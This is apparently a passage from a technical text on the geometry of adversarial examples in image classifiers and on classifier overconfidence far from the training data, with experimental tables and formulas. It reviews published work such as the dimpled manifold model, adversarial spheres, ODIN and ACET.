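Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed that attacks tend to move inputs off the data manifold because of how training shapes the decision boundary. They trained a small network on red and blue clusters arranged like the squares of a chessboard on a flat, horizontal sheet in three-dimensional space. The network learned a nearly horizontal boundary very close to the data, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones, rather than vertical walls between them.

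"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" describes training as two phases. In the first, the decision boundary moves close to the data manifold. In the second, which is usually slower, the boundary develops shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side. Shallow dimples are easier to learn than vertical walls, but they require the network's output to change steeply at right angles to the manifold. An attacker can use this steep slope to cross the boundary with a tiny step off the manifold.

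In this small experiment, the trained network's gradients pointed off the manifold much more than random directions would. They pointed almost straight up or down from the plane, while a random direction in three dimensions has on average only a third of its squared length at right angles to a plane. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues could measure only the average distance from test pictures to the decision boundary. This distance fell quickly over the first few epochs and then stopped falling, as the two phases would suggest.

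The model also offers a geometric explanation of the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures that looked mislabelled. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below each cat and ε above each dog. The attack moves the cats down by 2ε and the dogs up by 2ε, and the researchers swap their labels. A new network must place its boundary above the lowered cats, which now count as dogs, and below the raised dogs, which now count as cats. If it also leaves a gap of ε, its boundary ends up where the first one was, and it classifies ordinary cats and dogs correctly. Shamir and colleagues consider this explanation compatible with non-robust features. They leave open why attacks transfer between different kinds of network.

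### Attacks confined to the manifold

Shamir and colleagues tested their model on real pictures by approximating the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and then reconstructs it. They changed each number in the code slightly and recorded how the reconstructed picture changed. These changes span a flat approximation to the manifold near the picture. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder covered only planes and cars, and the ImageNet autoencoder covered only goldfish and white sharks.

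They then ran PGD in three ways: without restrictions, with every step projected onto this flat approximation, and with every step projected onto the directions perpendicular to it. The table gives the mean L2 distance at which each attack succeeded. Percentages are relative to the unrestricted attack, and the figures marked "about" are calculated from those percentages.

| Dataset | Unrestricted | On the manifold | Off the manifold |
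|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 1.01 | 3.68 (364%) | about 1.04 (103%) |
| CIFAR-10 | about 0.30 | 1.87 (623%) | 0.305 (101%) |
| ImageNet | about 0.15 | 0.849 (570%) | about 0.15 (102%) |

An attacker who has to stay on the manifold must move the input about four to six times as far as an unrestricted attacker, while one who has to leave it needs to move the input hardly any farther. This is weaker evidence that networks are vulnerable off the manifold than it seems, because the off-manifold attacker can also use far more directions. For MNIST, the code has 16 numbers, so the on-manifold attack has 16 directions and the off-manifold attack has 768.

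Shamir and colleagues published the comparison we need. They measured how long an ordinary adversarial perturbation is relative to its part along the manifold, and calculated the same ratio for a random vector. Converted into shares of squared length, their averages give approximately:

| Dataset | Features | Length of the code | Share on the manifold, random | Share on the manifold, adversarial |
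|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 2.4% | 3.3% |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the attacks leaned away from the manifold more than noise did, and the difference was small. On MNIST and ImageNet, they leaned towards it. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST differs because even a linear classifier does well on it.

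These shares also account for most of the difference in the attack distances. If the loss is nearly linear around a picture, an attacker restricted to directions along the manifold has to go ‖g‖/‖g_on‖ times as far, where g is the gradient and g_on is its part along the manifold. An unrestricted L2 attack roughly follows the gradient, so the measured ratios for adversarial perturbations should predict the extra distance. The predictions are 368%, 559% and 550%, close to the 364%, 623% and 570% in the first table. For a gradient pointing in a random direction, they would be 700%, 490% and 648%. These last figures follow the √(n/m) rule, which Fawzi and colleagues proved for attackers restricted to m randomly chosen directions.

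An attacker confined to the manifold is at a disadvantage mainly because the manifold has few dimensions. The same caution applies to another result from Shamir and colleagues. The part of a perturbation along the manifold, applied alone, produced just 8%, 4% and 2% of the whole perturbation's effect on the logits. In a linear model, these percentages would equal the part's share of the perturbation's squared length, which was 7.4%, 3.2% and 3.3%.

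The two parts of a perturbation look different to a person. The part at right angles to the manifold looks like noise. In one MNIST example, the part along the manifold darkens pixels to open the two loops of an 8, which would turn it into a 2. In a CIFAR-10 example, an attack confined to the manifold shortens a plane's wings and colours it like a bird.

### Errors on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. They encoded a picture as a short code z, changed the code by a small amount ζ, and decoded the result:

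$$\max_{\zeta} \; \mathcal{L}\bigl(f(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta)),\, y\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \zeta \rVert_\infty \le 0.3$$

For FONTS, the decoder was the program that draws the letters. For the other datasets, it was an image generator trained separately on each class. Separate generators matter because moving along the manifold can turn a 5 into a real 6, which a classifier would be correct to label "6". When Stutz and colleagues tried one generator for all classes, their examples crossed the true class boundaries too often.

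The attack worked, though on-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. They contained recognisable changes, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. They also behaved like ordinary test errors, in that the attack's success rate fell along with the test error as the number of training pictures grew from 250 to 40,000. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. For fully connected networks it stayed near 100% whatever the test error, unless the network had undergone adversarial training.

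Training on these on-manifold examples made the FONTS networks more accurate on clean pictures, especially when they had few training examples. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same clean accuracy. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, and that ordinary robustness is mostly separate from it.

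### Adversarial spheres

A classifier with very low test error can still make errors on the manifold close to a given input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), using two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions with radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points to classify which sphere a point lies on, and it made no errors on 20 million new points.

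They then ran PGD but rescaled the point after every step to keep it on its sphere, so the adversarial examples lie exactly on the data manifold. The attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. That is close for this space, where the nearest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows how this can happen. After a rotation of the axes, its logit is

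$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 - 1$$

and a positive logit means the outer sphere. The network is perfect only if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. Now suppose that half of them are 1.2 and half are 0.4, so that all are wrong. A typical point on the inner sphere has about half its squared length in each group, which makes the sum 0.8 and the answer right. An error requires more than 75% of the squared length in the first group. This is about eight standard deviations from the mean, so random testing will practically never find such a point. But an attacker can reach one from a typical point by moving about 0.26 along the sphere.

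When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points, 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the correct range, but the network again made no errors on 20 million random points. With unlimited fresh data, it learned a perfect solution.

They also proved a limit that applies to every model of this task. If a classifier gets a fraction p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

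$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The errors are furthest away on average when they all sit together in a cap around one pole. In high dimensions, however, nearly all of a sphere's area is close to its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area reaches almost to the equator. For n = 500 and 1% errors, the limit is 0.10. Doubling it would require an error rate of about one in 600,000.

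This is also concentration of measure, but on the manifold itself, so the strength of the limit depends on the intrinsic dimension. On a sphere in 20 dimensions, a 1% error rate would allow an average distance to the nearest error of about 0.5, half the radius. Gilmer and colleagues' attack found no errors in their experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions. If natural pictures in a class have about 20 intrinsic dimensions, the spheres are a poor model of them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

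*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a near-perfect, robust classifier for the spheres, so their geometry does not force every method to fail. The classifier works because two random points on the inner sphere are almost exactly √2 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. If we link all pairs closer than a threshold just above √2, the inner points form one dense cluster and the outer points stay isolated, even after a small perturbation.

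### On-manifold attacks on photographs

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, attacked image networks through the codes of image generators, much as Stutz and colleagues had done. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | PGD on the pixels | PGD on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
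| On pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| On code attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| On both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

Training against pixel attacks gave little protection from attacks on the generator's code, and training against code attacks gave none from pixel attacks. These results support the view that the two kinds of robustness are largely separate. They are weaker evidence for Xiao and colleagues' claim that on-manifold attacks are more powerful, because a small change to the code can change the pixels a great deal, so the two attacks were not limited to changes of the same size.

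Xiao and colleagues also ran a fairer experiment. They found the directions in which the training pictures of each class vary most and least, and limited an L2 attack to either the top 500 or the bottom 500. With the same budget, the attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 12% in the top directions and 22% in the bottom ones, so the network was more vulnerable in the directions in which real pictures vary most. A flat subspace with 500 dimensions is a crude approximation of a curved manifold with perhaps 20, but this result, like the MNIST and ImageNet shares, does not suggest that networks are especially sensitive off the manifold. For an adversarially trained network, with 1,000 directions in each set, the two accuracies were 58.74% and 66.43%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the top directions again did more damage, but their text gives the lower accuracy for the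 bottom directions, which would imply the opposite.

Their theory predicts the opposite. For two classes with normal distributions, the best linear classifier weights each direction by the difference between the class means divided by the variance. If two directions have the same difference but variances of 1 and 0.01, the second gets 100 times the weight. An ordinary attack on this classifier mostly changes the input along directions with little variance, as in boundary tilting. Real networks evidently use those directions less than this ideal classifier would.

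### Codimension

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, suggest that ordinary attacks leave the manifold because of its high *codimension*, the ambient dimension minus the intrinsic dimension. A CIFAR-10 class with 20 intrinsic dimensions has a codimension of 3,052. A robust classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The tube extends in all 3,072 dimensions, but the training data vary in only 20 of them, so a classifier can label the whole manifold correctly and still make errors nearby.

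Suppose a network's logit has a slope of 0.1 in each direction at right angles to the manifold. Clean training pictures hardly vary in those directions, so training does little to reduce these slopes. With a codimension of 3, the slopes combine into a gradient of length 0.17, and an attacker has to move the input a distance of 5.8 to lower the logit by 1. With a codimension of 3,052 and the same slope in each direction, the gradient has length 5.5 and a distance of 0.18 is enough.

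The concentric spheres, by contrast, have a codimension of 1. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the spheres because their samples were too sparse, and that adversarial examples can exist even when a classifier classifies every point on the manifold correctly.

A high codimension does not harm every classifier equally. Take a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, and suppose the data lie on a flat sheet. If we move an input x by v at right angles to the sheet, its squared distance to every training example X_i grows by the same amount:

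$$\lVert x + v - X_i \rVert_2^2 = \lVert x - X_i \rVert_2^2 + \lVert v \rVert_2^2$$

The closest training example stays the closest, so the label cannot change. For curved manifolds, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that nearest-neighbour classifiers are robust if the training examples are dense enough, and the required density depends on the manifold's intrinsic dimension rather than the ambient dimension. Adversarial training is less efficient in their analysis because it checks only small balls around the training examples, which may leave much of the tube around the manifold uncovered.

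The best boundary also depends on how we measure distance. For spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, the boundary most robust in the L2 norm lies halfway between them, 0.15 from each. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula puts the boundary most robust in the L∞ norm within about 0.033 of the inner sphere at its closest point when there are 500 dimensions, so no boundary is best for both norms.

If a network learns to ignore changes at right angles to the manifold, its gradient should lie mostly along the manifold. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use this *off-manifold robustness* to explain why the gradients of some networks resemble recognisable objects. Suppose the slopes along the manifold in the example above are also 0.1. Then only 0.65% of the gradient's squared length lies along the manifold, and the gradient looks like noise. If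 training reduces each off-manifold slope to 0.001, the share rises to 98.5%, so following the gradient produces changes that also occur in real pictures. Shamir and colleagues give a similar account of adversarial training, which in their model deepens the dimples and lengthens the route off the manifold.

The codimension of the region of inputs that a network labels confidently may also matter. Salvatore and colleagues found that this region has fewer dimensions in more robust networks. For an ordinary WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the region given one label with more than 90% confidence had about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real pictures of a class had about 10 by the same measure. Some of this relationship with robustness may come from the sampling method, which starts from random noise and follows the gradient until the network is confident. If a network is easy to fool, the samples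 barely move, so they keep nearly all the dimensions of the noise.

### How far can we trust a learned manifold?

All the results on photographs depend on an approximate manifold, and the error in the approximation can be larger than the adversarial perturbation. In the experiments by Shamir and colleagues, the average L2 distance between a test picture and its autoencoder reconstruction was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet. The adversarial perturbations had lengths of about 1.01, 0.30 and 0.15. On ImageNet, the original photograph was therefore more than 200 times further from the learned manifold than from its adversarial version. The paper also reports mean squared errors that imply smaller distances, but even those exceed the perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The problem is less severe because Shamir and colleagues used only the direction of the learned surface,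 not its position. However, the direction may also be wrong when the surface is that far from the picture.

Stutz and colleagues found that their results weakened as the manifold became harder to learn. On FONTS, training with on-manifold examples still helped when they replaced the true manifold with a learned one. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and almost disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, most of the supposedly on-manifold examples looked unrealistic.

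The comparison with chance also depends on the dimension chosen for the manifold. Shamir and colleagues encoded each CIFAR-10 image as 128 numbers, while Pope and colleagues estimated that the whole dataset has 13 to 26 intrinsic dimensions. A random perturbation has 4.2% of its squared length along a 128-dimensional manifold and 0.65% along a 20-dimensional one. If 3.2% of an attack's squared length lay along the manifold, that would be below chance in the first case and five times chance in the second, so the attack and the random control have to be measured against the same approximation of the manifold.

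Diffusion models now offer better ways to find the directions along the manifold. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) uses a diffusion model's *score*, the gradient of the log-density of noisy pictures. Changes in the score around a picture distinguish directions along the manifold from those perpendicular to it, accurately enough to move off-manifold perturbations back onto the manifold. *GeoEdit* (2026) makes many small changes to a picture's latent code, passes them through the model and finds the main directions in which the resulting pictures differ. It also proves a bound on the error in these directions.

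Both methods are meant for tasks such as editing pictures and interpolating between them, and neither can recover natural variation that the diffusion model failed to learn. They could still improve on the 2021 autoencoder measurements. A useful test would compare adversarial and random perturbations along the same estimated directions, for both ordinary and robust networks.

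## Why are classifiers confident about inputs unlike their training data?

Adversarial examples stay close to real pictures, but classifiers also give confident labels to inputs that resemble nothing in their training data. For the most common kind of network, this follows from how the network computes its logits.

### Labels for noise

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues also tested MNIST classifiers on random noise, in a larger experiment than the CIFAR-10 test described earlier. They drew 10,000 inputs, each made of 784 independent, normally distributed numbers, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above one half.

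| Classifier | Error rate on noise | Mean confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with ten separate sigmoids | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression (no hidden layer) | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | – |

Part of the problem is the softmax, which has to divide all the probability among the ten digits. A separate sigmoid for each digit can give all ten a low probability, but the network with sigmoids still made errors on two-thirds of the noise inputs. Softmax regression also makes these errors without any hidden layers, so depth isn't necessary. The errors also weren't spread evenly across the digits. The maxout network with softmax labelled 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s.

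Producing a particular label takes little more effort. On CIFAR-10, one gradient step from a noise sample towards a chosen class succeeded 75.3% of the time, averaged over the ten classes. It always worked for frogs and trucks, but 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class.

The noise samples have a Euclidean length of about 28, compared with about 9 for a typical MNIST digit, and half of their values are negative. A linear classifier's score w·x doubles when the input doubles, so inputs of greater length tend to get more extreme logits.

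### What the RBF network does differently

The RBF network never gave a digit more than half the probability. In its simplest form, such a network computes the probability of a class from the distance between the input and a stored centre μ:

$$p(y = 1 \mid x) = \exp\bigl(-\gamma \lVert x - \mu \rVert_2^2\bigr)$$

With γ = 0.1, the probability is 0.90 at distance 1, 0.41 at distance 3, and about 10⁻³⁴ at distance 28. The probabilities of the ten digits don't have to add up to one, so all of them can be close to zero.

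The fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25 still gave this network an error rate of 55.4%, but the network's average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. At most 12% of the mistakes can therefore have had confidence above 10%, so rejecting predictions below that level would have caught most of them. The attack was designed to cause errors, whether or not they were confident, so the result doesn't show how well an attack designed to cause confident errors would work.

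In exchange, the RBF network is worse at recognising new pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues say that RBF units cannot generalise very well because shifting a digit a few pixels sideways moves it a long way from the unit's centre, although it is still the same digit. They describe a trade-off in which linear units respond to everything in a certain direction, including things they shouldn't, while RBF units respond only near one point and miss much of what they should recognise. They tried to get both properties from deep RBF networks, but training failed, as it did for their other networks with quadratic units.

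### Confidence along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks almost always make confident predictions on inputs far enough from the training data. Their theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with ReLU or leaky ReLU units and the usual kinds of pooling.

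Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The point αx then moves along a ray that starts at the origin, passes through x and continues forever. The proof has four steps:

1. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, as described earlier, and has a finite number of pieces. Each piece covers a convex region of the input space, so a region that contains two points also contains the straight line between them.
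2. A ray that leaves a convex region can never come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k holds the weights and a_k is the constant. The gap between the logits of classes k and l is therefore α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l).
4. If class k has the largest v_k·x, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, and its probability tends to 1:

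$$p(k \mid \alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k} \exp\bigl(-\alpha (v_k - v_l)\cdot x - (a_k - a_l)\bigr)} \;\longrightarrow\; 1$$

The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have identical weights in a region. Ties for the largest v_k·x can then occur only in a set of directions with zero volume. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating this condition.

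With two classes and a logit gap of 0.5, the confidence is 0.62. If we ignore the constants, multiplying the input by ten raises the gap to 5 and the confidence to 0.99. In the two-input network from the earlier fast gradient sign method example, scaling the input (0.8, 0.5) by α moves it into the last linear region at α = 0.77, after which the logit is 2.3α − 2. The probability of class A rises from 0.57 at α = 1 to 0.93 at α = 2 and 0.999 at α = 4, even though making every feature four times as large adds no evidence for class A.

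Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, only means that the input has to be larger before the classifier becomes confident. With a temperature of 1,000, the two-class input has to grow by a factor of 10,000 instead of ten to reach the same confidence of 0.99. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, because the classifier's confidence on these inputs is high.

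The theorem doesn't apply to some architectures. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations for each input, keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation bounds them only for inputs like the training data. Even with bounded logits, confidence can be very high. If the logits of two classes can differ by at most 10, confidence can still reach 99.995%.

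### Pictures cannot grow forever

Pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled up without limit, and the theorem does not apply to images directly. To test how much of the effect remains, Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform random noise by the smallest factor that made an ordinary network 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They then clipped the results to the allowed pixel range. On every dataset, the networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the clipped images.

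Multiplying by 8.1 and then clipping produces a strange picture, with about 88% of the colour values at their maximum. Noise that never leaves the legal range is a milder test, and the results depend on the dataset. On blurred noise with the contrast stretched to the full range, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence was 82.5%, but the MNIST network's was only 46.3%. The theorem shows that nothing in the architecture prevents overconfidence far from the data, but a network's confidence on images within the legal range still has to be measured.

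Hein and colleagues also proved the opposite result for RBF networks with a softmax. Here the logit of class k is a weighted sum of bumps, one around each training point x_l:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl} \exp\bigl(-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert_2^2\bigr)$$

Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point. Add up the absolute differences between the weights of two classes, and let A be the largest such total for any pair. No two logits can then differ by more than A·exp(−γr²), which shrinks quickly as r grows. With K classes, every class gets a probability within τ of 1/K as soon as

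$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log \frac{A}{\log(1 + K\tau)}$$

For example, with γ = 1, A = 100 and ten classes, the classifier's confidence is between 9% and 11% on every input more than 2.64 away from all the training points. An adversarial example made from a training picture within the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit is at most 1.74 away from that picture, so this guarantee would not cover it.

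### How much of pixel space gets a confident label?

In a preprint of March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of legal pictures that a network confidently assigns to one class, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. They sample it by starting from random noise and following the gradient, clipping the pixels to the legal range after each step and stopping when the probability of the class passes 0.9.

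They then compute the variance λ_j of the samples along each of their principal directions and combine the variances into the *participation ratio*:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_j \lambda_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If 20 directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is 20. If one direction has a variance of 10 and ten others have a variance of 1 each, the ratio is 400/110, or about 3.6.

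The earlier figures for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions compared with about 10 for real pictures, are participation ratios. A second measure, based on distances to the two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real pictures. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 of 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for real pictures.

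CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, gave similar results. Real pictures typically score about 0.3 for a simple description such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues could alter noise until it scored 0.6, and the pictures still looked like noise. The participation ratio of these pictures exceeded 135,000, even when the text was a meaningless string of letters.

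If a classifier's output changes continuously with its input, then any picture with a probability above 0.9 is surrounded by a small ball of pictures that also exceed 0.9. The set of such pictures therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense, whether or not the network is robust. The participation ratio instead describes how evenly the samples spread over those dimensions.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust networks. It also varied between classes. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the ratio was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and samples from those classes were recognisable animals. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios ran from 1,397 to 3,016, and people could not recognise anything in the samples.

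Salvatore and colleagues argue that the large spread causes adversarial examples, because a set that fills most of the space is close to every picture. The correlation does not establish this, because nobody trained these networks to reduce the ratio and then checked whether robustness followed, and adversarial training could change both separately. Part of the correlation may also come from starting the samples at random noise, as noted earlier. In addition, robust networks give correctly classified test pictures only 60–70% confidence, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. The fixed cut-off at 0.9 therefore includes typical real pictures for an ordinary network and excludes them for a robust one, which could by itself make the robust network's set narrower.

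To support the causal claim, they calculate the distance from a random point to a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{distance}^2\bigr] \approx \frac{D - d}{6} + \max\left(0, \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2$$

R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the part of the distance perpendicular to the directions the ellipsoid spans, and it shrinks as d grows. The second term is how far the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge within those directions. For the 3,072 features of CIFAR-10, the estimated squared distance is about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

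The formula also shows that the set must be large as well as high-dimensional to be close. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1 has an expected squared distance of about 468, only slightly less than the 512 for a single point. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the 1.74 that the usual budget allows. The ellipsoid model makes it plausible that a wider spread brings the set closer, but with these numbers it doesn't produce adversarial examples of the usual size.

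### Training on noise

The most direct remedy is to show the network noise during training and penalise confident answers. Hein and colleagues call this confidence-enhancing data augmentation, or CEDA. It adds a term to the ordinary loss:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\bigl(f(x_i), y_i\bigr) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\Bigl[\max_k \log p(k \mid z)\Bigr]$$

The second term is the logarithm of the confidence on a noise picture z, so it is smallest when all classes are equally likely. Half of each training batch was noise, made from shuffled training pictures or uniform random values, then blurred and stretched in contrast.

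Goodfellow and colleagues had already found the weakness of this approach in 2014. A maxout network trained on Gaussian noise learned to make no errors on it, but a single gradient step from the noise still produced confident mistakes. ACET (adversarial confidence-enhanced training) addresses this with a technique from adversarial training. For each noise picture, it uses 40 steps of PGD to search within an L∞ distance of 0.3 for the input with the highest confidence, then penalises the confidence there rather than at the picture itself.

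These are the mean confidences of three CIFAR-10 networks in the 2018 experiments:

| Input | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial examples, ε = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

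Neither method raised the error rate on ordinary pictures, which was 8.87% for the ordinary network and CEDA, and 8.44% for ACET. Both greatly lowered confidence on house numbers, although neither had trained on them. They did not lower confidence on pictures from CIFAR-100, which show other kinds of object in the same photographic style. Noise is apparently too different from these pictures for training on it to lower confidence on them.

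ACET's effect on adversarial examples is surprising, since it trains only on altered noise. But its mean confidence of 63.3% on them overstates how well it distinguishes them from real pictures. When its confidence was used to detect adversarial examples, the AUROC was 0.512, which is practically chance. The ordinary network's AUROC was 0.034, which means it nearly always gave adversarial examples higher confidence than real pictures.

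ACET doesn't remove the effect that the theorem predicts, either. When Hein and colleagues repeated the scaling test on CIFAR-10, the network reached 99.9% confidence at a median scaling factor of 45.3 with ACET, compared with 8.1 without it. For CIFAR-100, the factor was 9.9 with or without ACET.

### Getting more out of the logits

A detector can process the network's output differently without retraining the network. The usual baseline, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in a paper presented in 2017, rejects an input if the network's confidence is below a threshold. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) improved on this baseline with two changes in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* and named the result ODIN.

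The first change is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a temperature T of up to 1,000. Every confidence then falls to just above 1/N, where N is the number of classes, but the ranking of inputs by confidence changes. Suppose a network with ten classes gives a photograph of a dog a logit of 10 for "dog", 9 for "cat" and 0 for every other class. It gives a foreign picture a logit of 5 for one class and 1 for each of the others. At T = 1, the dog's confidence is 0.73 and the foreign picture's is 0.86, so no threshold can accept the dog and reject the foreign picture. At T = 1,000, the dog's confidence is higher, at 0.1008 compared with 0.1004 for the foreign picture.

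At high temperatures, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others. This gap is 9 for the dog and 4 for the foreign picture. At T = 1, a single other class with a logit close to the top one is enough to lower the confidence, and real pictures often have such a class because some classes look alike. Liang and colleagues found that raising T above about 100 made little further difference.

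ODIN's second change is to apply the fast gradient sign method in reverse. It moves every feature by a small ε in the direction that raises the confidence in the predicted class, then measures the confidence again. To first order, the logarithm of the confidence S rises by ε‖∇ log S‖₁. Real pictures tend to have larger gradients than foreign ones with the same confidence, so this step raises their confidence more. The same large gradients make real pictures easy to attack. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), temperature scaling generally contributes more than this step.

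For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test pictures. The baseline then accepted 34.7% of crops from TinyImageNet, a set of small ImageNet pictures, while ODIN accepted only 4.3%. ODIN did much worse when the foreign pictures came from the same source as the training data. When they trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested it on the other 20, ODIN accepted 81.1% of the pictures from those 20 classes, and the baseline accepted 84.1%.

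The large gains may also depend on tuning. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) objects that the original method picks a new ε for each foreign dataset it has to detect, using examples from that dataset. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning data hardly mattered. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) tuned ODIN once on a separate collection of pictures and then tested it on datasets not used for tuning. For their CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet18, ODIN raised the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.967 on house numbers and from 0.873 to 0.875 on CIFAR-100. The architecture may explain some of the difference from the DenseNet results.

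### An extra class

A network can also have an extra output for "none of these", trained on a collection of miscellaneous pictures. In an ordinary ReLU network, the extra logit is a linear function far from the data, like all the others. The theorem therefore guarantees that the network will assign some class a probability near 1 there, but that class won't necessarily be the extra one.

Rashid and colleagues changed the formula for the extra logit so that it always wins in the end. Let G(x) be the activations of the network's last hidden layer. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of G(x), while the extra logit is a weighted sum of the *squares* of those activations, with positive weights:

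$$z_{\text{extra}}(x) = w \cdot G(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_i > 0$$

Suppose a classifier has a single activation g, and its logits are 10g for "cat" and 0.1g² − 5 for the extra class. "Cat" has the larger logit at g = 1 (10 against −4.9), but the extra class does at g = 200 (3,995 against 2,000). Rashid and colleagues prove that, in ReLU networks, the extra class has the largest logit far enough along almost any ray.

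PreLoad's developers tested the method on noise scaled up 10,000 times, with a threshold that accepted 95% of real pictures. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted all of the noise, as did a network trained by outlier exposure, which penalises confidence on miscellaneous real pictures rather than noise. A network with a conventional extra class accepted 20% on average, though this varied widely between training runs, and PreLoad accepted none.

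No camera produces such pixel values, so the results within the valid pixel range matter more. The figures below are averages over six datasets unlike the training data, two of which are noise.

| Method | Foreign inputs accepted, CIFAR-10 | Foreign inputs accepted, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| Conventional extra class | 5.7% | 27.5% |
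| PreLoad | 6.0% | 25.9% |

On realistic pictures, PreLoad and the conventional extra class perform equally well, within the margin of error. The guarantee doesn't reduce performance on these pictures, but the improvement comes from having an extra class and training it on other pictures.

### Bounds on confidence

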